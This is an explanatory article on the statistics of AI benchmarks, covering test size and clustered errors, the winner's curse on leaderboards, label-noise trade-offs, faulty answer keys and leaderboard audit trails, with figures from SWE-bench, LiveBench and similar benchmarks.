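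A short test can easily miss a real lead. If A's true lead is 4 points and the models are as similar as in the left column, a 500-item test will show a significant difference about 61% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 780 items. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point lead takes 969 questions, and Miller recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks.

The formulas above also assume that the items are unrelated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

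Comparing many models creates false positives. Sixteen equally good models form 120 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about six of those pairs would seem to differ significantly. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts its results for the number of pairs tested, including pairs that a researcher might not report.

None of these methods detects a faulty answer key. Suppose that 5% of the keys are wrong in the left column of the table. Model A matches 60% of the wrong keys and finds the true answer to 30% of those items, while B matches 20% and finds the true answer to 60%. By the correction formula from the first section, fixing the keys would lower A's score by 1.5 points and raise B's by 2, reducing A's lead from 4 points to half a point. On a test 100 times as long with the same proportions, the interval for A's lead would narrow to between 3.7 and 4.3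 points, which excludes the true lead.

### Why the top score is usually too high

The highest score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, even if every answer in the key is right. Suppose that ten models would each answer 75% of all possible questions correctly. On a set of 500 questions, each score has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the luckiest model comes first. On average, its score will be about 3 points too high if the models' results are unrelated, and about 2 points too high if their results have a correlation of 0.5.

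Statisticians and economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. In *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art"), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks. They used each benchmark's existing tasks to simulate the results if its makers had picked different ones.

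For a benchmark with $N$ tasks, they draw a random sample of $m$ tasks, in which a task can appear more than once, and rank all the models on it. They record how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. They repeat this $B$ times, usually 5,000, and calculate

$$\hat{b} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\text{sample score}_i - \text{full score}_i\right).$$

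Subtracting $\hat{b}$ from the top score gives the corrected score. The same calculation works for the second place and every place below it.

The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark. If two equally good models score 79% and 78% by chance, much of that gap would count as a real difference in samples of the full size. Smaller samples are noisier, so small gaps have less influence on which model wins. The square root then scales the result back to the full benchmark. Xu and colleagues prove that this removes most of the bias when $m$ is a very small share of $N$ and the models fall into groups with exactly equal ability. On SWE-bench Verified they drew about 268 of the 500 tasks, more than half, so practical tests of the method matter more than the proof.

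In one such test, they split each benchmark in half 200 times, picked the top model on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score was 2.38 points too high on average before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true ability, the correction reduced the average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction is therefore better at removing bias across many leaderboards than at finding the true score on any one of them.

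These are nine of the 14 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
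| WildBench v2 (chat) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 2 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | 67.9% | 4 |
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

The correction exceeds one point on 7 of the 14 benchmarks, and the two largest corrections are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

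To form tiers, Xu and colleagues find the range of ranks that each model occupies in at least 80% of the random samples. Models belong to the same tier if their ranges all have a rank in common. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks have more than one model in the leading tier. In February 2026, two entries shared first place on SWE-bench Verified. Each came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-place entry came first in 26%. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% expands the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified from 13 models to 24.

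The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. A robustness check gave a correction of 1.12 to 1.20 points, so the count of seven is less certain than the general pattern of small increases.

This correction deals only with luck in the choice of tasks. If an entry leads because weak tests accept its wrong fixes, it will lead in most of the random samples too. Stronger tests lowered the scores of leading SWE-bench Verified entries by 14.6 points on average, far more than the effect of the winner's curse.

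### Cleaner labels or more items

Researchers disagree about how to spend a limited labeling budget. Northcutt and colleagues advise practitioners to correct their test labels so that scores reflect accuracy in real use. Recht and colleagues suggest paying experts to label test sets. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that accepting noisy labels and collecting more of them can be the best way to find the better of two models.

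They consider a yes-or-no task and a fixed number of labels. The benchmark's makers can collect one label for each of many items, or several for each of fewer items and take the majority vote. If a share $q$ of the labels are correct and the errors are random, a true lead of $\varepsilon$ appears on average as

$$(2q-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

With 80% correct labels, a true lead of 5 points therefore looks like 3 points. Taking the majority of three labels per item makes 89.6% of the labels correct, and the lead then looks like 4 points, which is 1.3 times as large. But the same budget covers a third as many items, which makes the standard error 1.7 times as large. Because the standard error grows more than the lead, the comparison becomes less reliable. For example, if the models are truly 80% and 85% accurate, their errors are unrelated, and the budget is 1,500 labels, then using one label per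 item picks the better model about 98% of the time, and using three picks it about 95% of the time.

For three labels, the apparent lead grows by a factor of $1 + 2q(1-q)$, which is at most 1.5, while the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt's full proof covers any odd number of labels per item if the budget is large enough. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings by computer and found no exception for smaller budgets.

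The theorem has several conditions, and many of the errors in real benchmarks violate them:

| Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Each item has two possible answers | ImageNet has 1,000 classes |
| Annotators err independently, and most are right on every item | Annotators who saw one ImageNet class at a time could accept "passenger car" for a school bus |
| Labels are at least as accurate where only the better model is right as where only the worse one is right | Some text-to-SQL systems repeat the annotators' mistakes |
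| New items cost almost nothing | A FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days |
| Only the order of the models matters | FrontierMath's faulty keys preserved the order but greatly understated ability |

The theorem also limits how unevenly label accuracy can vary between items.

The condition about where labels are accurate matters most for rankings. Suppose only the better model is right on 15% of items and only the worse model is right on 7%, a true lead of 8 points. If 65% of the labels are correct on the better model's items and 90% on the worse model's, the worse model will appear to lead by 1.1 points. Collecting more items with one label each only makes that wrong result more certain. Five labels per item would put the better model ahead by 1.1 points. Dorner and Hardt mention that this could happen, for example, if a weaker model was trained on part of the test set.

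Majority voting wouldn't fix many of the other errors. If most annotators misread a class name, a majority vote among five of them will usually be wrong too, and only clearer instructions or an expert can correct it. Dorner and Hardt compare one vote with several votes from the same group of people, so their theorem doesn't rule out paying for experts.

The formula suggests that, if errors are random, a perfectly accurate label is a better buy than a noisy one only if it costs less than $1/(2q-1)^2$ times as much, where $q$ is the fraction of noisy labels that are correct. That limit is 2.8 times the price when 80% of the noisy labels are correct, but only 1.3 times when 94% are, and experts usually charge more than that. Paying experts to correct random errors is therefore rarely worthwhile when the aim is to rank models, though it can be worthwhile for errors that favour one model.

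Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for each item in a small sample, to find out where annotators disagree and improve the instructions, and then collecting one label for each remaining item. They make an exception for benchmarks that have to measure a model's actual accuracy.

Users of an existing benchmark can save money by choosing which items to check. An item on which two models give the same answer doesn't affect the gap between their scores, regardless of the answer key. To compare only those two models, users can therefore have an expert check just the items on which the answers differ, without revealing which model gave which answer. This measures the true gap but leaves both models' actual scores uncertain.

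### What a leaderboard should publish

Scores on a corrected benchmark are not directly comparable with those in older papers, which used the old answer key. Publishing a new model's scores on both versions lets readers compare it with older results and see how much the correction changed its score. A version number on every answer key would prevent mistakes such as comparing a score on FrontierMath version 2 with a record on version 1.

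If the leaderboard keeps each model's answers, anyone can rescore them when a label changes, without rerunning the models. This doesn't work if the benchmark's makers also reword the question, as BIRD's did. Wang recommends that leaderboards release results for every question, ideally with several answers from each model, so that outsiders can make paired comparisons. SWE-bench already publishes results for each task, which let Xu and colleagues calculate their correction.

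Ganhotra's rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", goes further. Each score would come with a record of who reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the benchmark's makers did about leaked solutions, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also include a separate score for that part.

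Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on one such benchmark, Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't describe the tasks, explain how it had checked them, or give results for other companies' models. A private test may be less exposed to contamination than a public one, but outsiders can't tell whether its answer key is more accurate.

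### Credit for data work

Audits take a lot of work, and research has traditionally given more credit for new models. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) call data the least incentivised part of AI development. Between May and July 2020, these Google researchers interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as cancer detection, wildlife protection and credit assessment. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa.

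Of the 53 interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a data problem that grows and causes damage later in a project, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. One team deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike, and rangers objected that the locations were wrong. The team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. Another team lost four months of medical robotics data because of missing documentation and changes to the data format.

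About a third of the interviewees described cascades that came from conflicting rewards. Developers often relied on nurses, rangers or farmers to collect data on top of their normal jobs, with little or no extra pay. A start-up founder in India recalled a community health worker who lost motivation because the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month no matter how good the data were. In a wildlife project, rangers often forgot to reset a GPS app, so it recorded their position every hour instead of every five minutes, and the data were useless to the model.

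The interviews show that data problems were common in these projects, but not how they compare with problems caused by algorithms. The researchers recruited some participants through personal contacts. The interviews also concerned deployed systems in high-stakes fields, where data are often scarce, and researchers who build public benchmarks face different pressures.

Conferences have since recognized data work more formally. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, renamed its datasets and benchmarks track the Evaluations and Datasets Track for 2026. Its call for papers now treats evaluation, including auditing and comparing AI systems, as a research subject in its own right. Papers from the track appear in the same proceedings as papers on new models (NeurIPS, 2026). Under a rule that NeurIPS (2026) announced in May, every new dataset must also come with machine-readable information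 about how it was made and its limitations.

These changes give researchers a place to publish audits and a reason to document new datasets, but they don't show whether universities and companies hire or promote people for such work. AI companies pay data suppliers large sums, mostly to produce training data, and that does little for someone who finds mistakes in a public test set.

AI has reduced the human work needed for some audits. OpenAI needed 5,097 reviews by engineers to build SWE-bench Verified, or three per problem. Its audit of SWE-bench Pro took 1,430 reviews, or about two per task, because engineers reviewed only the tasks that an automated filter had flagged.

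The AI agent that checked BIRD Mini-Dev cost only about $220 in total, not including the researchers' time. They confirmed errors in 83% of the questions it flagged, so they spent little time on false alarms.

Crowd workers are even cheaper for simple labels. Northcutt and colleagues paid roughly 10 cents per item for five opinions. AI helps most when the work would otherwise require a specialist, as with databases or research mathematics. On FrontierMath, the AI-assisted review found many errors that human reviewers had missed.

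People still have to check what the AI finds. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for SWE-bench, then examined 100 of the fixes that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 46% had basic logic errors and 29% fixed the main case but missed related parts of the code. But some of the new tests were too strict, and the researchers had to rewrite them.
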